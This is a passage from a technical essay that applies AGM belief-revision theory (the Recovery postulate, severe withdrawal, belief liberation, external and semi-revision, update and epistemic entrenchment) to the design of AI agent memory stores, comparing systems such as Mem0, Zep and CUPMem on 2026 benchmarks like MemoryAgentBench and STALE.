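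David Makinson, one of the three founders of AGM, replied that the counterexamples rely on information that a belief set does not contain. We judge that the reader should not regain the belief in the son because we know the book was their only reason for holding it. K does not record this dependence. Makinson held that Recovery is acceptable for a "naked" theory, meaning a set of sentences with no record of why anyone believes them, but fails for richer belief states.

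Hansson answered that people's beliefs always come with a structure of reasons, so it is difficult or impossible to find an example of a naked theory, one without that structure, about which anyone has intuitions. The lack of counterexamples to Recovery for naked theories is therefore weak evidence for it, since there seem to be no confirming examples either.

A further objection is that Recovery fails even for naked theories. It comes from Isaac Levi's view that an inquirer should try to preserve valuable information rather than as many sentences as possible. *Counterexamples to recovery and the filtering condition* (2003) argues that two belief sets can have the same informational value even when one is a proper part of the other. An agent that gives up c→s along with s may then lose nothing of value. But it is hard to say how much an agent may discard. Fermé and Hansson point out that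 Levi's construction permits an operation that throws away everything except logical truths whenever the agent gives up a belief.

Glaister (2000), in *Recovery recovered*, defended the postulate differently, arguing that its conflicts with intuition are "merely apparent". When people describe what they are giving up, they usually leave part of it out. On Glaister's analysis, the reader who learns that the book is a novel gives up three sentences together, s∨d, s∨¬d and ¬s∨d, rather than s∨d alone. Since s∨¬d is equivalent to c→s, and ¬s∨d is equivalent to c→d, the reader has given up the conditionals that would have restored the beliefs in a son and a daughter, so Recovery does not produce the counterintuitive result.

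Makinson's review of *Recovery recovered* suggests that his analysis and Glaister's may have something in common. The context of a conversation may show that a speaker means to drop a belief and everything that depends on it, but doing so again requires some record of what depends on what. Glaister's approach is hard to apply in practice because a user who tells an agent that a book is fiction will not add that it should also forget "Cleopatra had a son or no daughter". With a belief base, a request to give up "Cleopatra had a son or a daughter" (s∨d) is enough to get the same result.

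Chopra, Ghose and Meyer argue in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery* that whether a withdrawn belief should return depends on where the information comes from. In their version of the example, an agent that believes Cleopatra had a son is told that she had no children, and later hears that she did. If the two reports came from different sources, the agent need not believe again that she had a son. If they came from the same source, the second report cancels the agent's only reason for dropping that belief, so the agent should restore everything it dropped.

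This is persuasive when a source takes back its own mistake, because the agent's reason for withdrawing the belief no longer stands. But that reason can survive even when the same source speaks twice. In the version with the novel, the friend might mention a minute later that Cleopatra did in fact have a child. The book is still a novel, so the reader still has no reason to believe that she had a son.

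I side with Hansson on recovery, at least for agent memory. Even if Makinson is right, his defence covers only belief states that keep no record of reasons, and a list of separate notes is not such a state. An agent comes closer to such a state when it replaces its notes with a running summary, which is a reason to keep the notes.

### Recovery makes no difference to a single revision

AGM builds revision out of contraction. To revise by α, the agent first gives up ¬α and then adds α:

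K \* α = (K ÷ ¬α) + α

To revise by α under the Levi identity, an agent contracts by ¬α and then adds α. If the contraction satisfies the five basic postulates other than Recovery, the resulting revision satisfies all six basic postulates for revision, whether or not Recovery holds. *Contraction without Recovery* (Fermé 1998) credits this result to AGM and to Makinson (1987). Recovery makes the agent keep extra sentences of the form ¬α→β when it contracts by ¬α, but α implies all of these, so the agent has them after adding α even if the contraction removed them.

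Fermé constructs pairs of contractions in which one satisfies Recovery and the other also gives up a conditional that would bring back lost beliefs, such as s↔d in the Cleopatra case. Both contractions lead to the same revision, so a reader who learns that Cleopatra had no children reaches the same belief set with either one.

An agent that only replaces old facts with new ones may therefore never show whether its contraction satisfies Recovery. To test this, someone has to make the agent give up a belief without a replacement and then supply the belief again. But the objections also apply to repeated revision, since Chopra and colleagues report that John Cantwell constructed cases like Cleopatra's for it.

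One can also go in the other direction and define contraction from revision. The Harper identity says that the agent should keep whatever it would still believe if it learned that α was false:

K ÷ α = K ∩ (K \* ¬α)

Schulte proves in *How do the Harper and Levi Identities Constrain Belief Change?* that, under mild assumptions, a contraction can be derived from a revision through the Harper identity if and only if it satisfies Recovery. Anyone who rejects Recovery must therefore reject the Harper identity too. For a memory system, this means that a good procedure for replacing facts does not automatically provide a good one for deleting them. If a designer implements "forget that Cleopatra had a child" by asking what the agent would still believe if she had been childless, s↔d survives, because both sides are false of a childless Cleopatra.

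### Severe withdrawal

Since the conditionals cause the trouble, one could look for an operation on belief sets that removes them. The most plausible attempt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is severe withdrawal, which Hans Rott and Maurice Pagnucco studied in 2000. It uses an entrenchment ordering, which ranks beliefs by how reluctantly the agent should give each one up. Write α < β if β is more entrenched than α. When an agent gives up a sentence α that is not a logical truth, the standard AGM rule and severe withdrawal keep different beliefs:

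- The AGM rule keeps β if α < α∨β.
- Severe withdrawal keeps β if α < β.

In the Cleopatra case, α is c and β is c→s. The sentence c∨(c→s) is a logical truth, so it is more entrenched than c, and the AGM rule always keeps c→s. Severe withdrawal keeps c→s only if the reader would be more reluctant to give it up than to give up c. The reader believed c→s only because they believed s, so severe withdrawal can remove it.

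Severe withdrawal removes far too much because its entrenchment ordering ranks every pair of beliefs, even unrelated ones. If p is no more entrenched than q, giving up q means losing p as well. So for any two beliefs that are not logical truths, at least one cannot be given up without losing the other. The encyclopedia's example is a scholar who believes that her car is parked in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other, but severe withdrawal allows this for at most one of them. An agent that used it to delete a note about dental insurance would also lose every belief it held less firmly, which might include Ana's birthday.

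The encyclopedia's revision of July 2026 describes the search for a plausible contraction on belief sets without Recovery as still open.

### Logics in which Recovery is impossible

Recovery depends on being able to express the conditional that brings a lost belief back, and some languages cannot express it. A store that can hold only "Ana has a peanut allergy" and "Ana has a food allergy", where the first implies the second, has three closed sets: the empty set, the set containing only the food allergy, and the set containing both. An agent that believes both sentences and gives up the food allergy must end with the empty set. Adding the food allergy back restores only that sentence. The agent cannot regain its belief in the peanut allergy, because the language cannot express "if Ana has a food allergy, it is to peanuts". A memory that stores only simple records, such as a person, an attribute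 and a value, has the same limitation.

Giorgos Flouris and colleagues found the general condition while studying description logics, the formal languages that engineers use to write ontologies. Wassermann states it as follows. A logic is decomposable if, for all sets A and B such that Cn(∅) ⊂ Cn(B) ⊂ Cn(A), there is a set C with

Cn(C) ⊂ Cn(A) and Cn(B ∪ C) = Cn(A)

Here A is what the agent believes, B is what it gives up, and C is what it has left. The equation requires that adding B back to C restores A. No suitable C exists in the allergy store. Flouris showed that a logic allows a contraction that satisfies all six AGM postulates exactly when the logic is decomposable. Recovery alone causes the difficulty, because any logic whose Cn satisfies the three conditions given earlier, including monotony, allows a contraction that satisfies the other five postulates.

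Dropping Recovery without a replacement would let an agent forget everything at each contraction. Márcio Ribeiro and colleagues proposed Relevance as the replacement. According to Wassermann, every logic that meets the three conditions allows a contraction that satisfies Relevance and the other five postulates. For belief sets in classical logic, Relevance and Recovery are equivalent given the other postulates. In the allergy store, Relevance lets the agent drop the peanut allergy because it implies the food allergy. This supports treating Relevance as the more basic norm, and Recovery as a consequence of it when the language is rich enough and the agent's beliefs are logically closed.

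Gaißer, Klumpp and Ribeiro (2026) note in *Constructive Preference Relations* that the classical constructions of contraction are too weak to capture Recovery in linear temporal logic, which can express that something will happen next, eventually or always. A newer construction, which represents the agent's beliefs by the possible futures they leave open, does satisfy Recovery. To give up α, the agent adds some futures in which α is false and keeps only the beliefs that hold in all the resulting futures. Adding α back excludes exactly the futures the agent added, so every original belief returns.

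Klumpp and Ribeiro (2024), in *Effective AGM Belief Contraction*, had already proved that this logic has infinitely many AGM contractions that no program can compute, and infinitely many that programs can compute. The computable ones can use a ranking of futures by plausibility. For the contraction to succeed, the ranking must provide a most plausible future in which α is false. Gaißer and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every such ranking, whether it always does. They therefore describe ways to build rankings that always work, such as using a finite list of plausibility levels or preferring futures in which some event happens sooner.

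### Learning the same belief again

Recovery concerns beliefs that an agent gets back by adding them again. A withdrawn belief can also return because whatever was blocking it has gone, or because someone restores an earlier state of the store. The store must keep different information for each of these cases.

When an agent relearns a belief it had withdrawn, as with the latchkey, it needs no record of the past. It adds the belief back to its base, and the consequences follow again from the rules still there. The original deletion should therefore have satisfied Relevance, so that those rules were kept. If the agent had also deleted "if I have my key, I can get into the house" when it lost the key, finding the key would not restore its belief that it can get in.

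A store that records requests to forget also needs a rule for when those requests stop applying. Suppose a user asks the agent to forget her phone number, and the agent keeps a marker that stops it from storing the number again. If she later gives the agent the number herself, the agent has to lift the marker.

### Removing what blocked a belief

Sometimes an old belief returns because the agent loses its reason for rejecting it, even though the agent has learned nothing new in its favour. Booth, Chopra and colleagues (2005), in *Belief Liberation (and Retraction)*, call this liberation. In their main model, the agent keeps a sequence of everything it has been told, giving more recent sentences higher priority. To work out what it believes, it goes backwards from the latest sentence, accepting each one unless it would contradict those already accepted. To give up α, it goes through the whole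 sequence again and accepts each sentence unless α would then follow. This is like the earlier procedure for finding one remainder, except that it runs over the agent's entire history rather than just its current base.

The worked example is the sequence (¬p∧¬q, p, p→q). Let p be "Ana is coming to dinner" and q be "Ben is coming to dinner". The agent first hears that neither is coming, then that Ana is, and then that Ben will come if Ana does.

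| Sentence, latest first | Working out current beliefs | Giving up p |
|---|---|---|
| p→q | accept | accept |
| p | accept | reject |
| ¬p∧¬q | reject | accept |

The agent first believes that both are coming. It then learns that the message about Ana concerned a different dinner, and it gives up p. The oldest message no longer conflicts with anything the agent has accepted, so the agent now believes that neither is coming.

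Ordinary contraction cannot produce this result, because Inclusion does not allow it to add beliefs. If the agent had kept only the base {p, p→q}, giving up p would have left {p→q} and no opinion about who is coming. Booth and colleagues therefore drop Inclusion as well as Recovery. They show that an agent that uses liberation in the Levi identity still satisfies the basic AGM postulates for revision.

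In a more general model, the agent has a ranked list of fallback belief sets and moves to the first one that does not imply α. This can give odd results: with the list (p, ¬p), an agent that only needs to stop believing p immediately comes to believe ¬p. The model based on a sequence of messages seems safer for a memory store, because any belief that returns follows from what the agent was told.

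Frances Johnson and Stuart Shapiro proposed a similar operation for belief bases, called reconsideration. The agent keeps every sentence that has ever been in its base, along with a ranking, and rebuilds the base by choosing the best consistent selection from the whole record. This corrects mistakes that result from the order in which information arrived. For example, suppose that an agent hears three things about a restaurant dinner:

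1. Ana says that it is on Friday.
2. A more reliable booking email gives the date as Saturday, so the agent drops Friday.
3. The restaurant's own website, which is more reliable still, says that it is closed on Saturday, so the agent drops Saturday.

The agent now has no date. If it had read the website first, it would have rejected the email and kept Friday. With reconsideration, it goes back to the full record, accepts the website, rejects the email and accepts Ana's message. Tether, a memory system described in a later section, also reinstates beliefs automatically.

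To restore beliefs this way, the store must keep the withdrawn entries, their ranking, and the reason the agent withdrew each one. The agent needs the reasons partly to respect deletions. If a user asks the agent to forget a true fact, nothing in the record contradicts that fact, so rebuilding the base from the full record would restore it. The agent therefore has to record the request as a constraint on what may follow from the rebuilt base. If the user wants the text itself erased, the agent must also erase it from the history, and that entry can then never return this way.

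Recording why a belief was withdrawn also lets an agent distinguish errors from changes in the world. Suppose an agent withdraws the entry that Peter Sagan rides for Bora-Hansgrohe when it adds a later entry that he rides for TotalEnergies. If the later entry turns out to have been a mistake, the agent should believe the earlier one again. If the later entry was true and Sagan has since left TotalEnergies, the earlier one should stay withdrawn. The agent withdraws the TotalEnergies entry in both cases, so it needs a record of the reason to tell whether to restore the earlier one.

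### Restoring an earlier state

A user may also want to undo a change, such as an accidental deletion. Adding the deleted sentence back is often not enough. Suppose the agent with the insurance notes gave up q on Monday by removing both facts, leaving {p→q, r→q}. On Tuesday it stored Ana's birthday, u. On Wednesday the user asks it to undo Monday's deletion. Adding q would not bring back the notes about Ana's job and her union, as the earlier example showed.

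The agent could restore a snapshot of the store from before the deletion, which recovers all four notes exactly but loses the birthday. Alternatively, it could log which entries each operation adds and removes, then put back p and r and leave u alone. A log also lets the agent undo one operation without undoing everything that came after it. Edits to a model's weights, which a later section covers, are harder to undo because they leave no list of removed entries.

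A log is not always enough to decide whether to restore a withdrawn note. If the agent learned on Tuesday that Ana now works part time, restoring the note that she works full time would make the store inconsistent. The agent then has to treat the old note like any incoming information that conflicts with the store.

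## Adding a belief that may conflict with the store

Revision is the operation for incoming information that may conflict with what the agent already believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six basic AGM postulates for it, for a belief set K and sentences p and q:

- Closure: K \* p = Cn(K \* p).
- Success: p ∈ K \* p.
- Inclusion: K \* p ⊆ K + p.
- Vacuity: K \* p = K + p whenever ¬p ∉ K.
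- Consistency: unless p contradicts itself, K \* p is consistent.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences p and q lead to the same result, K \* p = K \* q.

If K does not contain ¬p, Vacuity turns revision into expansion, so the agent adds p and keeps everything. If K does contain ¬p, the postulates require little. K + p then contains every sentence, so Inclusion rules nothing out. The encyclopedia points out that an agent could satisfy the postulates by forgetting everything except p and its consequences whenever there is a conflict. It could also acquire unsupported beliefs. Suppose K contains ¬b, "Ana does not live in Boston". K then also contains b→x for any sentence x, such as "Ana owns a boat". An agent that learns b and happens to keep this conditional will conclude that Ana owns a boat.

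A belief base prevents both faults. Inclusion becomes B \* p ⊆ B ∪ {p}, so the only entry the agent can gain is p. Relevance prevents the agent from removing unrelated entries. If an agent with the base {¬b, u}, where u is Ana's birthday, learns b, it must end up with {u, b}.

The Levi identity, K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, also works for a base. Suppose the agent has stored

B = {s, ¬(s∧b), u}

where s is "Ana lives in Seattle" and the second entry says that she does not live in both cities. A message then says that she lives in Boston. The first two entries together imply ¬b, so the agent must give up one of them before adding b. If it gives up s, the result is {¬(s∧b), u, b}, and it follows that Ana does not live in Seattle. If it gives up ¬(s∧b), the result is {s, u, b}, and Ana has two homes. Some people do, so logic leaves this choice to the agent's ranking of its beliefs, which the next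 section covers.

### Adding first and repairing afterwards

Hansson proposed reversing the two steps for belief bases. In external revision, the agent adds the new sentence and then removes whatever contradicts it:

B \* p = (B + p) ÷ ¬p

The order in the Levi identity is called internal revision. External revision is closer to how agents often work, since an agent may write down a message and notice only later that the message contradicts an older note.

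The repair never removes the new entry, p. If a set X together with p implies ¬p, then X alone implies p→¬p, which is equivalent to ¬p. So p is never needed to imply ¬p, and Relevance requires the agent to keep it.

External revision needs a base, because all inconsistent belief sets are the same set. Suppose one agent knows about Ana's travel plans and another knows about Roman history. If each adds a sentence that contradicts something it believes, both end up with the same belief set, and no repair can recover what either of them knew.

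The two orders can also lead to different results on a base. Suppose the agent has stored "Ana is vegetarian" and "if Ana is vegetarian, she eats neither fish nor beef". The same set of entries rules out both "Ana eats fish" and "Ana eats beef", so under internal revision, Uniformity requires the agent to give up the same entries whichever it learns. But a sensible person who learned that Ana eats fish might doubt the rule, since some people who call themselves vegetarian eat fish, while one who learned that she eats beef might doubt that she is vegetarian. External revision permits this because the agent adds the new entry before choosing what to give up. It therefore contracts a different base in each case, and Uniformity only compares contractions of the same base.

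If an agent is interrupted between the steps of internal revision, it has lost the old belief and not yet gained the new one. An interruption during external revision leaves a contradiction in the store, but the agent has lost nothing.

### Whether the new sentence should always win

Both orders keep the new sentence. The encyclopedia describes Success as the most controversial of the six postulates, since a reasoner may find some statements too implausible to accept from anyone. A defender can reply that revision starts only after the reasoner has decided to believe the input, but an agent still has to make that decision about the sentences its memory receives from users, tools and web pages.

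Tests of agent memory often take Success for granted. In one part of the benchmark MemoryAgentBench, agents read lists of facts in which later statements contradict earlier ones, and they are supposed to accept the newest statement. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) ran this rule as a simple program, which answered 80.25% of the questions correctly. For 67 of the questions it missed, the expected answer follows only from statements that the rule had overwritten. For example, one list says that the capital of India is New Delhi and later that it is Grosseto, a town in Italy, but the answer key has New Delhi. Two language models that read the whole list answered 10.4% and 11.9% of these 67 questions correctly, compared with 84.7% and 82.6% of the questions the program got right. A high score on this test therefore mostly indicates that an agent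 accepts the newest statement.

An agent that weighed the new statement against its store would keep New Delhi. Semi-revision allows this. The agent adds the input and then restores consistency by giving up whichever entries it values least, and the input may be one of them:

B ? p = (B + p) ÷ ⊥

Let d be "the capital of India is New Delhi" and g be "the capital of India is Grosseto", and let the base be {d, ¬(d∧g)}. Adding g makes the base inconsistent, but any two of its three entries are consistent. If the agent then contracts by ⊥ (a contradiction), it can drop any one of the three, and dropping g means rejecting the input. External revision by g would contract by ¬g instead. Only d and ¬(d∧g) help to imply ¬g, so the agent would have to drop one of them.

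Semi-revision protects an agent from a false statement only if the statement contradicts something in the store. Suppose the agent reads on a web page that Ana's dentist has a new bank account, and the store has no entry about the old one. Nothing conflicts, so the agent stores the claim and may later send money to that account.

Credibility-limited revision can stop this. The agent revises by p if p is in a set C of credible sentences, and otherwise leaves its beliefs unchanged, even if p is consistent with them. The method therefore violates Vacuity as well as Success. In a related method, David Makinson's screened revision, the agent protects a set of core beliefs by rejecting any input that contradicts them. A user's instruction to ask before spending money could be one of these core beliefs. In selective revision, an agent can accept part of a message, for instance that Ana has moved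 but not that she has changed her bank details.

Some memory designs already have rules of this kind. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users over long periods, requires most candidate memories to meet four conditions. The user must have stated or confirmed the fact explicitly, and it must be about the right person or thing, useful in later sessions, and hard to look up elsewhere. Only the first two conditions concern credibility. The rules also exclude the assistant's own speculation. By contrast, Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a commercial memory system that gives facts stated by the agent "equal weight" with those stated by the user. Mem0's example is an agent saying that it has booked a flight for March 3. Credibility depends on both the source and the subject, since the agent is a good source for its own bookings but a poor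 one for what the user enjoys.

The set C cannot represent this, because it contains sentences without their sources. A sentence looks the same in C whether a user or a web page stated it. One solution is to store "the page says that the dentist has a new account" and decide separately whether to believe the page. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper about smart glasses, proposes something similar, in which unconfirmed conclusions remain "candidate states" until they satisfy a write policy or the user confirms them. Success is harmless for a record of what someone said. It is also reasonable for most of what users say about their own lives, but not for everything an agent reads.

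### Corrections and changes in the world

Even when an input is clearly credible, the agent must work out whether the old entry was a mistake or has gone out of date. Katsuno and Mendelzon argued in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) that no single set of postulates is adequate for both cases. Revision corrects mistakes, while update records changes in the world, such as a pay rise or the effects of a robot's actions.

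In the standard example, a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. Let p be "the book is on the table" and q be "the magazine is on the table", so the agent's base is {p↔¬q}. A robot then puts the book on the table, and the agent learns p.

If the agent treats this as revision, Vacuity applies because p does not contradict the base. The agent adds p, keeps p↔¬q, and concludes that the magazine is not on the table. This would be correct if someone had looked at the table and reported seeing the book, but not if someone had put the book there, since that does not remove a magazine.

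In an update, the agent considers each situation that its beliefs allow and works out what the robot's action would do in it.

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Only the book is on the table | Only the book is on the table |
| Only the magazine is on the table | Both are on the table |

The agent now believes p and has no opinion about the magazine. It has lost p↔¬q even though p contradicted none of its beliefs, so update rightly violates Vacuity. Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates include a weaker rule, under which an input the agent already believes changes nothing.

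Update has its own limitations. Suppose a database lists table 7 in office 1, and a new record lists it in office 2. Friedman and Halpern show in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that update always explains such observations by recent changes, so the agent concludes that someone moved the table. The agent never considers that the old record was wrong, which would be a reason to doubt other records from the same inventory. Under Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates, an inconsistent store also stays inconsistent after any update, whereas revising it by any consistent sentence makes it consistent.

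Timestamps remove much of the difficulty. Suppose the agent records that either the book or the magazine, but not both, was on the table at time 1. If someone reports that the book was there at time 1, it follows that the magazine was not. If the robot puts the book there at time 2, nothing follows about the magazine at time 2. The agent removes nothing in either case, so Vacuity holds again.

Friedman and Halpern conclude that revision can apply to a changing world as long as the truth of each sentence stays fixed. "The block is on the table" can become false when the block moves, but adding "at time 0" prevents this. When they rewrite Katsuno and Mendelzon's kind of update using dated sentences, it meets every requirement of AGM revision except the requirement that the agent rank all the possibilities in a single order.

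But an agent also has to answer questions about the present. "Ana lived in Seattle in March" doesn't imply that she lives there in June. The agent has to assume that facts persist until it learns otherwise, and this inference is not monotonic. Some facts, such as "Ana is in Lisbon this week", also expire without any new message. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) calls this time-based expiry and distinguishes it from belief revision. The revision postulates don't cover it because they only constrain how an agent responds to an input, so the agent needs to include an end date when it writes such an entry.

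A store needs two kinds of date to handle both corrections and changes. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) calls them valid time, when a fact was true in the world, and transaction time, when the database recorded it. Suppose the store records that Ana has lived in Seattle since January, and in June the agent learns that she lives in Boston.

- If she has just moved, the agent ends the valid time of the Seattle entry in June and starts that of the Boston entry then.
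- If the address was always wrong, the agent ends the transaction time of the Seattle entry and adds a Boston entry whose valid time starts in January.

When someone asks where Ana lived in March, the answer should be Seattle in the first case and Boston in the second.

### How current stores write

Mem0 used to have a language model compare each new fact with existing memories and choose one of four operations, which *EvoMemBench* (2026) lists as ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NOOP (do nothing). In April 2026 Mem0 replaced this with a method that only adds facts. According to Mem0's *Platform* migration guide, if a user moves from New York to San Francisco, the store keeps both facts with information about when each applied. Mem0 says it made the change because comparing facts was slow and because overwriting and deleting sometimes destroyed information that mattered later.

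Zep, another memory system, links facts in a graph and gives each link a period of validity. According to *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), its engine, Graphiti, resolves contradictions by marking the old link as no longer valid, without overwriting it. In *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, Orogat and Mansour (2026) consider this the strongest mechanism among the memory systems they compare, but note that it invalidates one link at a time and does not recheck related facts. A later section discusses this problem. Other systems combine these ideas. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes MemStrata, which replaces old facts by a fixed rule and records both kinds of date, and APEX-MEM, which only adds to its store and works out what has changed when someone asks a question.

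The table compares three write rules with the base versions of the postulates, counting only entries the store treats as current. "Append only" means adding undated statements.

| Write rule | Success | Inclusion | Vacuity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 before April 2026 | not always, since it can do nothing | not if it merges old and new text | no guarantee | only for conflicts the model notices |
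| Zep | yes | yes | if it invalidates only contradicted facts | only for conflicts it detects |
| Append only | yes | yes | yes | no |

None of them guarantees Extensionality, because a language model may treat two wordings of the same fact differently.

Appending is expansion, so it satisfies every postulate in the table except the one that makes revision difficult. Orogat and Mansour give the example of a store that contains "Deadline: March 15" and "Deadline UPDATED: April 20". Both entries have the same status, and a search may return either. *TEPA* (2026) tested stores on simple conflicts from MemoryAgentBench. An append-only store scored 0.583, while one that kept only the latest value scored 0.890. Ranking the latest value first in the search results isn't enough either. Murshed compared two setups that both ranked the current version first for every question. When the prompt left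 out the dates, their accuracy still differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another, most likely because of outdated versions further down the results.

Rewriting also has drawbacks. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions about facts that had changed during a conversation. The model answered 92% correctly with the full conversation, but 77% when it had to maintain a memory of limited size. Mem0's results suggest the same. Its score on such questions rose from 79.5 to 93.6 with the new method, but Mem0 also changed how it searches, so adding without deleting may not explain the whole gain. On BEAM, a test with conversations of a million tokens, the new method scored lowest on resolving contradictions, at 35.7. The old method has no BEAM score for comparison.

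A store can also record the conflict itself. *StateFuse* (2026) tested stores that keep contradictory statements and label them as contradictory. These stores revealed the contradiction in every task that had one, while a raw log and a store that kept only one value revealed none. In a simulated agent task, keeping the ambiguity and letting the agent decline to answer was safer than picking a value before checking it. In the theory's terms, such an agent stops external revision after the first step and postpones the repair until it has better evidence.

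### Conflicts that are not explicit

All these rules depend on the agent noticing a conflict. The benchmark STALE, which Chao and colleagues published in May 2026, tests whether agents notice conflicts that nobody states. It has 400 scenarios and 1,200 questions, and the relevant messages are placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

Half of the conflicts are between two messages about the same attribute, such as a home in Seattle and later a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, a change in one attribute undermines a belief about another. For example, a user who had got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat, which suggests a move to somewhere much hotter. The three questions test different abilities. In the case of the cyclist with the broken leg, they are:

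- State resolution: does the user still cycle to work?
- Premise resistance: since the user cycles every day, can you write a bicycle maintenance plan?
- Implicit policy adaptation: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The overall scores of 55.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.0% for the prototype memory system, CUPMem, conceal large differences between the questions.

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same attribute | Gemini 3.1 Pro, other attribute | CUPMem, same attribute | CUPMem, other attribute |
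|---|---|---|---|---|
| State resolution | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Premise resistance | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Implicit policy adaptation | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually knew that the old belief was out of date when asked directly, but it accepted the belief again when a question assumed it. Chao and colleagues count this as a failure, and it clearly is when the user broke a leg the day before. But a question's assumption is also an input. If the user wrote three months later, "since I cycle every day, can you write me a maintenance plan?", the best explanation might be that the leg had healed. Premise resistance conflicts with Success because it requires the agent to reject its latest input. Whether the agent should reject it depends on how long the old evidence stays reliable.

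LightMem was the best of the existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested. When the new message arrived, LightMem found the old entry among its three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but it judged that only 3.3% of the old entries it found needed an update. Vacuity requires an agent with no other knowledge to keep the old entry in a case like this, because "I broke my leg" does not contradict "I cycle to work every day" in propositional logic. An agent can therefore satisfy all six AGM postulates and still fail most of STALE. The postulates only help if Cn includes enough knowledge of the world to reveal the conflict.

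CUPMem gets that knowledge from a language model. It sorts memories into categories such as health and routine. When a message changes one category, it also searches others that the change might affect. The model then decides what to do with each old entry. Marking an entry as unknown is a contraction with no replacement. For example, a broken leg is a reason to stop believing that the user cycles to work, but it does not show how they travel instead. When answering questions, CUPMem relies only on active entries and does not assume anything it has marked as unknown, which explains its high scores on premise resistance. It did worse than Gemini at using the new information in a plan, perhaps because it ran on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

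Results for newer models are scarce. icedreamc's *STALE and CUP-Mem*, the project's code repository, adds a score of 28.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only the conflicts between different attributes and turned them into episodes in which an agent leaves a team and returns after its teammates have changed the shared information. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3% with no special treatment of old memories and 88.8% with TRACE, which checks whether each memory is still valid when the agent returns. These two scores are not comparable with the original ones because the task is different.

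On a smaller set of these episodes, with a Qwen model, CUPMem scored 80.6% and TRACE 58.9%. CUPMem used nearly two million tokens per episode, about four times as many as TRACE, because it checks old entries whenever new information arrives, including many that no later question will need.

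## Ranking beliefs by how hard they are to give up

When a new message conflicts with the store, the postulates require the agent to give something up but rarely determine what. Peter Gärdenfors proposed making this choice with an ordering called epistemic entrenchment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, and an agent should give up the least entrenched beliefs first. Laws of nature explain more than single facts, so an agent should usually keep the law and doubt the fact when the two conflict.

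Tettamanzi's *Logic for AI* (2019) gives an example with four stored beliefs: only aqua regia stains gold, sulphuric acid is not aqua regia, the acid in the bottle is sulphuric acid, and the speaker's wedding ring is gold. Together they imply that the acid will not stain the ring. If it does, at least one of the four must be false. On Gärdenfors's view, the speaker should keep the two beliefs about chemistry and choose what to give up from the beliefs about the bottle and the ring.

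### The five conditions

Write p ≤ q if p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q if p is less entrenched. Gärdenfors and Makinson's conditions for an ordering on a belief set K are:

- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q.
- Conjunctiveness: p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, then p ∉ K if and only if p ≤ q for every q.
- Maximality: if q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth.

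Dominance holds because an agent can't give up "Ana has a food allergy" and still believe that she has a peanut allergy, so the belief about the food allergy must be at least as hard to give up. Conjunctiveness holds because an agent can give up p∧q by giving up just one of p and q. Since p∧q implies both, Dominance also makes it no more entrenched than either, so it has the same rank as the less entrenched of the two. Minimality puts everything the agent does not believe at the bottom, and Maximality reserves the top for logical truths. The first three conditions also make any two sentences comparable, because at least one of p and q is no more entrenched than p∧q, which is no more entrenched than the other.

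Contraction follows the AGM rule from the discussion of severe withdrawal. When an agent gives up a belief p that is not a logical truth, it keeps a belief q if p < p∨q, meaning that it is more reluctant to give up p∨q than p. Since p∨q is false only when p and q are both false, such an agent finds it more plausible that p alone is wrong than that both are, so it can keep q.

### Two agents with the same beliefs

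The ordering is easier to picture using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Adam Grove arranged these worlds in concentric spheres around the ones that fit the agent's beliefs. One can also number the worlds, with 0 for those that fit the beliefs and higher numbers for more far-fetched ones. A belief's entrenchment is the number of the lowest-numbered world in which it is false.

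The two agents from the first section both believe that Ana lives in Seattle (s) and is on Pacific time (w). The first worked out the time zone from the city, and the second found it in a calendar setting.

| World | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| s and w | 0 | 0 |
| w but not s | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 1 | 2 |
| s but not w | 3 | 3 |

Both agents now give up s, which has entrenchment 1 for each of them. The sentence s∨w is false only in the world where s and w are both false, so it has entrenchment 1 for the first agent and 2 for the second. The first agent therefore loses w, while the second keeps it. This leaves the first with Cn({s→w}) and the second with Cn({w}), the same beliefs they had after contracting their bases. The ordering now records where w came from, as the list of entries did before.

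In this model, an agent that revises by a sentence comes to believe whatever holds in all the nearest worlds where that sentence is true. If the agents learn that Ana does not live in Seattle, the first has no view about her time zone, and the second still believes she is on Pacific time.

### Giving up conjunctions consistently

AGM has two supplementary postulates for revision, which concern conjunctions:

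- Superexpansion: K \* (p∧q) ⊆ (K \* p) + q.
- Subexpansion: if ¬q ∉ K \* p, then (K \* p) + q ⊆ K \* (p∧q).

Together they mean that if q is compatible with what the agent would believe after learning p, then learning both at once has the same result as learning p and then adding q. In Grove's model, this holds because if some of the nearest p-worlds are also q-worlds, those are the nearest worlds where both are true. Grove proved that the revisions obtained from spheres are exactly the ones that satisfy all eight postulates, and the same holds for revisions obtained from entrenchment.

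Hans Rott found an equivalent condition that is easier to test. If an agent learns that Ana has moved to Boston or Denver, its new beliefs must be the ones it would hold after learning that she moved to Boston, the ones it would hold after learning that she moved to Denver, or only the beliefs common to both.

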